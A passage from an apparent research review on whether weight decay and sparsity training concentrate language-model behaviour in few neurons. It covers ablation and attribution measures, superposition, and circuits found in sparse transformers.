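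Weight decay isn't sufficient for sparsity either. Li and colleagues trained MLP-Mixer, whose mixing layers stayed dense, with a decay of 0.03.

Their ViT, which did use weight decay, had 6.3% of its neurons active, more than twice the figure for T5. The two models also differ in data, task and optimiser, so this comparison doesn't show that decay reduces sparsity. When Li and colleagues trained ResNets with SGD and with Adam, Adam produced sparser activations in some layers and about the same sparsity in others.

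### What the sweeps measured

The sweep with the most relevant model size is by Muhtar and colleagues, who trained 1.2-billion-parameter language models using AdamW with five strengths of weight decay. They were studying why the later layers of deep models often contribute little. They counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. The table converts their scores into numbers of layers.

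| Weight decay | Validation perplexity | Useful layers (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.63 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 13 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 11 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 10 |

Decay up to 0.1 improved perplexity, and a decay of 3.0 ruined the model. The number of useful layers rose by only one. More decay also reduced the variance of the last layer's output and increased the share of weights close to zero, which Muhtar and colleagues call sparsity. They didn't report how many neurons fired.

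The rise in near-zero weights is also less informative than it sounds, because Muhtar and colleagues counted weights below fixed cut-offs, such as 0.01, and shrinking all weights uniformly moves more of them below any such cut-off. If weights follow a normal distribution with the typical size calculated above, about 20% are below 0.01 in magnitude with a weight decay of 0.1, and about 59% with a weight decay of 1.0. The distribution has the same shape in both cases, and uniform shrinkage does not change which neurons fire.

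In *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) focused on attention, where decay reduces the rank of products of weight matrices, but they also set decay separately for attention and feed-forward weights. In models with 125 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, they found that raising decay above 0.1 generally improved perplexity when applied to feed-forward weights but began to hurt it when applied to attention weights. Stronger decay on feed-forward weights can therefore improve a model, though perplexity doesn't show whether the improvement involves sparser activity.

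*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a sweep of weight decay from 0 to 10 on several tasks. Pruned models matched the full models more closely as decay increased. This fits the idea that decay concentrates a network's computation in fewer components, but those components could be directions in the weight matrices rather than neurons.

*Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. It examines 64 ViT-Tiny models, which are small image transformers, trained to recognise traffic signs, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on their activations. Weight decay affected the SAEs more than any other training setting did. The SAEs kept reusing the same small set of features when decay was below about 0.01, but used a diverse set when it was higher.

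This doesn't mean that more neurons fired, because an SAE can use more or fewer features than there are active neurons. Weight decay may also change the scale of a model's activity, and an SAE trained with an L1 penalty is sensitive to scale unless researchers correct for it. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that more decay always leads to fewer distinct components.

### Unused and dead neurons in language models

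The closest evidence about the number of distinct neurons comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). One of its experiments measured the share of neurons that were nearly unused in a language model after 24,000 steps of training on simple children's stories. The model had 30 million parameters and six layers, each with 1,536 GELU neurons.

With AdamW and a decay of 0.1, only about 0.9% of neurons were nearly unused. The learning rate peaked at 0.002 and then fell, and the run was long enough for decay to shrink a weight without any gradient by roughly nine-tenths. This counts against the idea that a typical amount of decay removes many neurons, although a result from one decay strength can't show how the share of nearly unused neurons changes with decay.

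The researchers also trained the model using Adam with an L2 penalty. When they adjusted the penalty so that neurons with larger gradients had stronger decay, about 1.3% of neurons were nearly unused. When they instead made all neurons' gradients equal and kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay the same, 30.7% were nearly unused. They suspect that noise in their adjustments contributed to this. The difference still suggests that neuron loss depends on how decay compares with each neuron's gradient, not only on the average strength of decay.

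Some larger models do have many dead neurons. *Aurora* (2026), which introduces an optimiser of that name, reports them in two released language models. In Rnj-1, a large share of neurons in the early layers were dead, but after the tenth layer the share was consistently below 0.1%. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all the datasets tested, which included code, mathematics and ordinary text, so the choice of sample doesn't explain them. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the first layer's 8,192 neurons were dead.

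Training recipes usually apply the same decay coefficient to all feed-forward layers, so decay alone doesn't explain why the dead neurons are concentrated in the early ones. The researchers suspect that initial weight size and model size matter. Decay could still contribute by preventing dead neurons in the early layers from recovering.

### Why the two-layer theory may not carry over

In two-layer networks, weight decay can remove neurons that reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty. AdamW weakens this effect. The typical weight size calculated above, √(η/(2λ)), doesn't depend on the size of a neuron's gradients, because AdamW rescales them. The weights of a neuron with small, noisy gradients therefore settle at about the same size as those of a neuron with large gradients. Only neurons with almost no gradient, such as dead ones, keep shrinking. This may be why so few neurons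 were nearly unused in the 30-million-parameter model.

Normalisation also lets a transformer lower the penalty without removing neurons. If we halve the embeddings and the output weights of every attention and feed-forward layer, all the token vectors become half as long, but normalisation cancels the difference and the model makes the same predictions. The sum of squared weights falls while every neuron keeps the same share of its layer's output.

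Condensation relies on the small error that weight decay leaves once a network has fitted its data, but a language model never fits its data that closely. Even the best model in the 1.2-billion-parameter sweep had a perplexity of 14.83, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of about 2.7. The error due to decay is therefore likely to be a small part of what changes the direction of the neurons' weight vectors.

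Training may also be too short. If the condensation equations applied to a language model with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the angles between neurons would halve about every 23,000 steps. A run of 100,000 steps would reduce them by a factor of about 20, compared with about 600 in the last stage of the two-layer experiment. The equations assume plain gradient descent, so this is only a rough comparison.

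These points don't rule out that weight decay affects neurons in transformers, but they do mean that any effect has to be measured rather than inferred from a theorem about the best two-layer network.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

The basic experiment is to train a ReLU transformer with decay coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, using the same data and several sets of starting weights. Leaving out biases and the learned scale in the normalisation would remove two sources of side effects from decay. Separate runs could add biases, with and without decay, to test the argument about thresholds.

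Researchers also need to compare the models at the same loss. Activation sparsity changes as models train, and in the 1.2-billion-parameter sweep, a decay of 0.1 lowered perplexity by about 5%, so a model with more decay could be sparser simply because it has learned more. If researchers compared the runs partway through, when each reached the target loss, the learning rates might also differ. It would be better to choose the length of each run so that it completes its learning-rate schedule at the target loss. Comparing the models after equal numbers of steps would be a useful check.

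Two further comparisons would help to identify the cause:

- Applying decay only to the feed-forward weights in some runs, and only to the other weights in others, would show whether decay acts on the neurons themselves or on the token vectors that reach them.
- Training without decay, but adjusting the learning rate so that each step turns the weights as far as in a run with decay, would show whether faster turning explains the result.

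Researchers would test the first claim about sparsity by measuring the share of neurons active on each token. They would test the second by recording how often each neuron fires over millions of tokens, including code and several languages, and counting the dead neurons and the distinct directions among the rest. The possible explanations predict different combinations of these results.

| What more decay mainly does | Active neurons per token | Distinct neurons in use | Result if weights turn equally fast without decay |
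|---|---|---|---|
| Only shrinks weights | No change | No change | No change |
| Removes weak neurons | May not change | Fewer | Neurons remain |
| Makes neurons turn faster | Probably fewer | Uncertain | Same as with decay |
| Counteracts a downward shift in pre-activations | More | Uncertain | Extra activity doesn't appear |

Researchers may not need to train all the models themselves. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes transformers with 162 million to 3.4 billion parameters, trained with no weight decay, constant decay or decay during only part of the run. They use squared ReLU, which gives exact zeros, and their normalisation has no learned scale. Counting active neurons in these models would be a good first test, and the runs with temporary decay could show at what stage of training decay matters.

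*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes another set of models, based on Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with up to 4 billion parameters and trained with several strengths of weight decay. These models could be used to check whether the result holds for gated layers, though the Llama-2 models would require a cut-off for counting a neuron as inactive.

Testing the third claim, that a behaviour depends on few neurons, requires ablation. Researchers would choose a fixed set of behaviours that every model can perform, then ablate neurons to find how many each model needs for each behaviour. That number could fall even if the same share of neurons fires on each token, or stay the same while thousands of other neurons die.

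## Whether behaviour in ordinary language models runs through few neurons

Researchers can test whether a behaviour depends on few neurons by ablating neurons in any trained model, without new training runs. They have already found several such behaviours in ordinary language models. In one model with more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons, about 200 are enough to make a verb agree with its subject, though many of these also respond to other things. The model uses SwiGLU, which rarely outputs exact zeros, so exact zeros can't explain why so few neurons are enough.

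### How researchers measure concentration

Researchers first choose a number that captures the behaviour. For a choice between "is" and "are", it could be the difference between the two words' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. They then estimate each neuron's effect on that number, rank the neurons, and report how many they must keep to preserve the behaviour or remove to destroy it.

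The most direct way to estimate a neuron's effect is to ablate it alone. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, so ablating each one separately would take 458,752 runs per prompt. Attribution estimates the effects of all the neurons at once. In its simplest form, it multiplies a neuron's output by the gradient of the chosen number with respect to that output. If the output is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, setting the neuron to zero should lower the number by about 0.6. This estimate treats the model as linear, so researchers usually rank neurons by attribution and then check the result by ablation.

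Suppose 4 neurons have an effect of 20 each and another 20 neurons have an effect of 1 each. The total is 100, and the 4 strongest neurons carry 80% of it. It takes 14 neurons to reach 90% and 19 to reach 95%, so the count depends heavily on the target. The participation ratio needs no target. It divides the squared sum of the effects by the sum of their squares:

(Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ² = 100² / (4 × 20² + 20 × 1²) = 10,000 / 1,620 ≈ 6.2

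The ratio would be 24 if all 24 neurons had equal effects, and 1 if a single neuron had the whole effect. A value of 6.2 means the behaviour is about as concentrated as one that depends equally on six neurons.

Both measures assume that effects add up. If either of two neurons can do a job alone, removing one changes nothing, and single ablations give both an effect of zero. Researchers therefore also test whole groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores for this:

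faithfulness = (m_group − m₀) / (m_full − m₀)

completeness = (m_rest − m₀) / (m_full − m₀)

Here m is the chosen number, and its subscript shows whether the full model is running, only the group, or everything except the group. The value with all the neurons ablated is m₀. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with all neurons ablated, 4.6 with only the group and 1.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect group would score 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

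The result can also depend on what replaces a neuron's output. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because those outputs were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on the neurons much as it would on a constant, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Setting neurons to zero can't distinguish reliance on a constant output from reliance on information that varies between questions.

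### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of unfinished sentence, such as "The parents" and "The secretaries near the cars". They paired each sentence with one that changed a noun's number, such as "The parent" for "The parents". They used 300 pairs of each kind to rank the neurons and 40 others to test the result. To build a circuit of a given size, they kept the highest-ranked neurons and fixed every other neuron at its average output.

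They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers prefer because they expect single neurons to be hard to interpret. They also tested two attribution methods:

- Integrated gradients moves a neuron's output in small steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each requiring its own gradient calculation.
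- RelP needs only one gradient calculation, because it treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. SiLU, for instance, multiplies a pre-activation of 2 by 0.88, and RelP holds the 0.88 constant.

RelP also halves the gradient wherever a gated layer multiplies two terms. If the terms are 3 and 4, their product is 12, and each term times its gradient is also 12. Without the halving, the two terms would receive a total credit of 24.

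With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features to work equally well. With RelP, they did not need to be larger. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Results were similar in the Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Some of the earlier pessimism about neurons may therefore have come from how researchers measured them. Arora and colleagues note that previous comparisons used the entries of the layer's output vector instead of the neurons' own outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times as large. They attribute the difference to the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately and so encourages features to line up with neurons during training, but not with the entries of the output vector.

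The figure of 200 counts a neuron once for each token position at which it matters, so there may be fewer distinct neurons. For example, one neuron in layer 19 appears at three positions in the same kind of sentence. However, attention still worked normally and the other neurons supplied their average outputs, so the 200 neurons had to determine whether the verb was singular or plural but didn't have to produce a sentence by themselves. A two-way choice in four kinds of sentence is also a narrow behaviour.

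A second experiment covered two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five answers. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's outputs by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

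Changing the output of one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. The result is strong evidence that single neurons can have large and understandable effects. It doesn't show that 23 neurons are enough for the task, because the researchers chose them by hand and left the rest of the model running.

### Small groups that recur across prompts

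Researchers chose the agreement and capitals behaviours in advance, perhaps because they expected clean results. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons without specifying a behaviour. They found the five neurons with the highest attribution in each layer for each of ten million prompts, then looked for neurons that appeared together unusually often. They tested each group on new prompts by removing it and, separately, by keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers.

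One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers measured the damage from ablation by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's probabilities for the next token don't change. On random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons did almost nothing. Keeping the six and removing all but four of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053. The researchers always kept those four, which are important on a large share of all prompts.

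This group is also an example of how single ablations can mislead. With the rest of the six layers already ablated, removing any one of the six neurons left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so a ranking based on single removals would have missed all six. Removing the two most important neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

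Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Groups of up to 16 neurons did so on about 6.7%. The most common groups handled set phrases or suppressed particular words, though each grammar group covered many prompts. The other 90% of prompts may involve behaviours spread over many neurons, or the method may have missed the relevant groups. For example, it analyses only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find neurons that act at earlier positions.

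Shilov and colleagues speculate that training concentrates a computation in a few neurons when it is common and needs an exact answer, because other functions interfere less with a small dedicated group. They didn't test this, and their method also finds common behaviours more easily.

Even a small group of neurons that changes an answer may contain more neurons than necessary. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their outputs with those from a simpler question whose answer is Simba. This reversed the preference between the two answers in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, while replacing the outputs of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that reversed the preference had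 one to eight neurons.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. A behaviour may therefore need only a few neurons without depending on one particular set. The subsets had similar effects on rephrased versions of the same question but much weaker effects on other questions, so the few neurons that can change one answer don't necessarily control answers to other questions of that kind.

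### Removing the ability to write code

An older experiment tested whether broad abilities depend on separate neurons. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while preserving its performance on general text. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute output on code by the same average on general text, so a neuron with averages of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 6. They removed the highest-scoring 2% of neurons, recalculated the scores because other neurons might take over, and repeated the process.

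The table gives the largest gap found between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop in accuracy on general text. A larger gap means the two abilities separated more cleanly.

| Model | Activation function | Dropout in training | Gap when pruning feed-forward neurons (points) | Gap when pruning attention units (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | ReLU | 0.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa-355M | GELU | 0.1 | 58.3 | 41.5 |
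| Galactica-1.3B | GELU | 0.1 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | GELU | None | 46.2 | 46.6 |

The ReLU model separated most cleanly, but it led RoBERTa by only 1.3 points, while the GELU models differed from one another by up to 12. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout matters instead, since Pythia was the only model trained without it. The models also differ in size, training data and training task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout or ReLU.

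These results are better evidence that neurons specialise than that behaviour depends on only a few of them. Each pruning step removed thousands of neurons from the billion-parameter models. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%, so many of the removed neurons were useful for both. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that the effect of such pruning on a model's overall capabilities remains unknown.

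### How sparse neurons can serve many features

The main theoretical reason to doubt that behaviours have their own neurons is superposition, in which each feature is spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has 10 neurons and represents each feature by activating a different pair. The layer can then represent 45 features, one for each possible pair. An input with one feature activates only 2 neurons, which gives 80% activation sparsity, but each neuron helps represent nine features.

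Later layers can detect a feature by adding the outputs of its two neurons. If active neurons output 1 and the input contains only the feature for neurons 1 and 2, the sums are as follows.

| Neurons that represent the feature | Number of such features | Sum of their outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Either 1 or 2, and one other | 16 | 1 |
| Neither 1 nor 2 | 28 | 0 |

A threshold between 1 and 2 picks out the right feature. But if the feature for neurons 3 and 4 is also present, four absent features reach a sum of 2 as well, including the one for neurons 1 and 3. So the scheme works only if few features occur together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the typical case as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features. With 1,000 neurons, pairs alone could represent 499,500 features.

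Sparse firing is therefore no evidence against superposition. In this example it is what makes superposition possible.

### Neurons with several meanings in trained models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues gave early evidence that language models represent some features of text with combinations of neurons. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect more than 100 features from the outputs of a limited number of neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated features. One responded to six unrelated word sequences, and detecting a particular sequence required a combination of such neurons.

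In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to a single broad feature, such as French text or Python code. They caution that they couldn't prove this, because they would have had to rule out every other feature. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, though some features split into finer ones and others showed no clear trend. Probes can show that a neuron's output carries information, but not that the model uses it.

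An intervention on two GPT-2 models suggests the opposite effect of size, though two models are too few to establish a trend. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the one performing the action. Ablating them reduced performance by 9.4% in the model with 124 million parameters but by only 0.8% in the one with 355 million. The larger model may spread this information over more neurons, or the selection may have missed the neurons that matter.

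Polysemantic neurons are common, but they don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature adds 1 to both outputs, while the other adds 1 to the first output and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, yet half the sum of the outputs recovers the first feature exactly, and half the difference recovers the second. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives such rotations as one alternative explanation for polysemantic neurons, and notes that researchers haven't measured how much each cause contributes in trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

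Some neurons only appear to be polysemantic. A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about both rivers and money may be detecting the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that such neurons encode the form of a word and shouldn't count as evidence of superposition.

More direct evidence that trained transformers compress features comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which traced the connections in a one-layer transformer whose token vectors have 256 entries. One strong connection made "utions" more likely after "IN", although that sequence never occurs in the training text, so the connection could only make predictions worse. Connections like this are likely when a model squeezes many features into a small space. Here that space is the token vector rather than the set of neurons, so the result doesn't show how many features each neuron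 serves.

### What sparse firing contributes

If a ReLU model has 12 layers and 30 neurons fire in each, at most 360 feed-forward neurons contribute at one token's position. But attention also brings in information from earlier tokens, so a 20-token prompt can involve 7,200 firings, any of which could affect the final answer.

Sparsity limits how many neurons are active on one prompt, but many more can be active across a set of prompts. If each prompt activated a random 3% of a layer's neurons at the final token, about 95% of the layer's neurons would have fired at least once after 100 prompts, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The firing rates in T5 don't show whether a single behaviour uses the same few neurons on every prompt or a changing set.

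Llama shows the opposite combination, with concentrated behaviour but little activation sparsity. Szatkowski and colleagues had to keep about 48% of its neuron outputs, or roughly 220,000 neurons per token, to stay within 1% of the pretrained model's average accuracy. That is about a thousand times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. The methods aren't equivalent, since one replaces outputs with zeros and the other with averages. Still, the difference in neuron counts is so large that the number a model needs for general performance is a poor guide to the number it needs for one narrow behaviour.

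Sparse firing could still make concentration more likely, for example by reducing interference between neurons. Comparing Llama with T5 can't show whether it does, because the two models differ in too many other ways. Comparing otherwise similar models, some of them trained to be sparse, would give better evidence.

### Neurons that suffice and neurons that serve only one behaviour

A few neurons can be enough for one behaviour while also being used for others. In the layer with 10 neurons and 45 features, two neurons are enough to represent any one feature, but ablating those two would also disrupt the 16 other features that use one of them. A researcher who tested only the first feature would find it perfectly concentrated in two neurons and miss the disruption to the other 16.

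The agreement circuit in Llama contains neurons with mixed roles. One has a negative output on plural subjects in English and a positive output on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another has a positive output after pairs of names such as "Chen and Sandino" and a negative output on plural forms in other languages. Arora and colleagues also found a neuron that contributes to sums ending in 7, whose automatic description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797. This neuron may only prepare the model to write a 7, and seem to have two functions because the description is too narrow.

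Researchers can test whether neurons chosen for one task also serve others by ablating them and measuring the effect on the other tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in six models, using the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution for each task. Ablating the neurons chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Several behaviours within a broad domain can therefore share neurons that are specific to that domain.

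The six-neuron group for "an" seems more specific. Shilov and colleagues found 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed their tests, and 99.7% of them ended in "an". But the tests count only large effects of the whole group, so a single neuron could have a smaller role in many other predictions. Their search also assigned each neuron to only one group at a time, although they acknowledge that a neuron may be part of several mechanisms.

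## Whether training for sparsity concentrates behaviour

Several research groups have trained sparse language models and compared them with ordinary models of similar design, which helps to show whether sparsity concentrates behaviour. Some of the sparse models have a limit on how many neurons can fire, and others on how many weights can be nonzero.

### An early attempt with softmax linear units

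In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, an activation function in which a large pre-activation in one neuron shrinks the outputs of the other neurons in its layer. It multiplies each pre-activation by a share that grows steeply with the pre-activation, and the shares in a layer add up to 1. In a layer of three neurons with pre-activations of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the outputs are about 3.64, 0.045 and 0.045.

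*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the result as a larger share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept, with no loss in language modelling. But *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) repeats a warning from the original researchers that lower activity can hide polysemantic neurons without removing them. An output as small as 0.045 can still carry information that later weights amplify. A model can therefore look more readable because people inspect only its strongest outputs.

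Later methods avoid this problem by setting the weaker outputs to exactly zero.

### Keeping 64 entries of each token vector

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, used a TopK function, which keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. They applied it to the token vectors that each layer passes on, not to the feed-forward neurons. These vectors had 1,024 or 2,048 entries, of which 64 stayed active. The researchers phased the function in over the first 20% of training and left it out of the last two layers. The models had 8 to 24 layers and trained on about 20 billion tokens.

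Takahashi and colleagues measured how selective each entry was using entropy, which is low if an entry responds to only a few of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The average entropy was about 9.4 in the early layers of an ordinary 24-layer model, and between 6 and 7 in the TopK models. If the logarithms are natural, this is roughly the difference between responding equally to 12,000 tokens and to 670.

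The researchers also increased single entries while the model wrote a story. Increasing one entry associated with work led to text about a power plant and its engines, while increasing another produced little except number words. Single entries can therefore have recognisable effects, but the researchers report no such test on the dense models, so these effects can't be attributed to sparsity.

Training for sparsity made the models perform much worse. The table compares 24-layer models on perplexity and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing gives about 25% accuracy.

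| Entries per token vector | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, TopK | ARC-Easy, dense (%) | ARC-Easy, TopK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 56.3 | 30.5 |
| 2,048 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 64.1 | 32.6 |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the TopK models' task accuracy as largely on par with that of the dense models. This is hard to reconcile with the ARC-Easy results, where the TopK models did little better than guessing. Even the wider TopK model, which predicted text about as well as the narrower dense one, answered far fewer of these questions correctly.

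### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov and colleagues applied the limit to the neurons themselves. Each feed-forward layer of their Sparse Transformer computes the ReLU outputs, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. They trained the model, which has five layers and 256-entry token vectors, on about 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories.

A layer has M × 256 neurons, where M is the width multiplier. The researchers trained 35 models, with M from 1 to 64 and K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. They summarised the final loss with the formula

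L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

The formula predicts that cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and that making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss, but its errors can still be large compared with the effect of K. For M = 32 and K = 8, it predicts a loss of 1.44, while the real model reached 1.466, an error about half the size of the effect of cutting K from 64 to 8.

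Dead neurons limit how far extra width can help. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues gave new random weights to neurons that almost never fired, but 22.9% of neurons were still dead with M = 64 and K = 8. Only 3.5% were dead with M = 32 and K = 8, so the researchers chose this model for their other experiments. It has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 8 (0.1%) are active on each token. A dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach the same loss.

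To test how interpretable the neurons were, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most. The model then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on each of 20 other passages. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
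| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

This is good evidence that limiting the number of active neurons makes single neurons easier to describe, because neither a worse loss nor a wider layer explains the gap. The stories are very simple, though, and the neurons mostly respond to concrete things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

### Circuits in the Sparse Transformer

A neuron can be readable without having much effect on any behaviour, so Korznikov and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons that could reproduce the model's next word on 16 prompts. A median of 12 neurons was enough to preserve 95% of the word's original probability, and only one prompt needed more than 50. The table gives four examples.

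| Predicted word | Neurons in group | Probability with only the group (% of original) | Probability without the group (% of original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 11 | 96 | 20 |
| better | 10 | 97 | 4 |
| door | 49 | 95 | 2 |
| mirror | 3 | 96 | 91 |

The group of neurons for "eat" completes a sentence about a hungry boy. Some of these neurons respond to single words such as "something", one responds to hunger, and others in later layers promote verbs. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely.

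Three neurons were enough for the model to produce "mirror", but it hardly needed them, evidently because it could produce the word in other ways. Attention may be one of these, because the researchers left it running and didn't subtract the probability the model would give the word with no feed-forward neurons. Arora and colleagues did subtract this baseline in their study of Llama, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

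Korznikov and colleagues didn't extract circuits from their dense models either. Twelve neurons is a small number, but a dense model trained on the same stories might also need only a few.

They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on activity, to imitate the third layer of the Sparse Transformer. When a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's average activity. Each dense neuron corresponded mostly to a mixture of about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two unrelated patterns.

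Superposition predicts this result, but the numbers only measure which neurons were active together, and no neurons were ablated. Up to eight sparse neurons fire at once, so some of the 20 dense neurons may have been responding to the other sparse neurons. The dense layer also had an eighth as many neurons as the sparse layer, so its smaller size may explain the mixing as much as the lack of a limit on activity.

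### Training with one weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections between neurons and the rest of the model, rather than the neurons' activity. They trained transformers on Python code with AdamW and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in magnitude in each matrix to zero. If a row of weights is 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 and the limit is two, it becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. A weight at zero still receives a gradient, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to replace one of the others.

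The models started dense and became gradually sparser, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also kept at most a quarter of the activations at each point in the model. They found that some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the balance between performance and circuit readability.

Gao and colleagues then used 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could reach a chosen loss while every other component stayed at its average value. The components included neurons, attention channels and the points where layers read from or write to the token vectors. They measured the size of each resulting circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect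 its components.

A sparse model and a dense model had similar loss on ordinary code, but at the same task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. When the researchers removed the circuits and left everything else running, performance on the tasks became much worse, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 components and 9 edges, and it includes two feed-forward neurons.

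1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, so it detects where the string starts.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, a later attention head looks for the token that the first neuron marked.
4. The head copies the second neuron's value from that token. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

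The two neurons and the attention head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which nine are used for closing strings. Some of these components also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the circuit isn't reserved for this task.

A second circuit allowed a stronger test. It determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao and colleagues gave the complete model such lists, and it made this mistake. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

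### Fewer edges or fewer neurons

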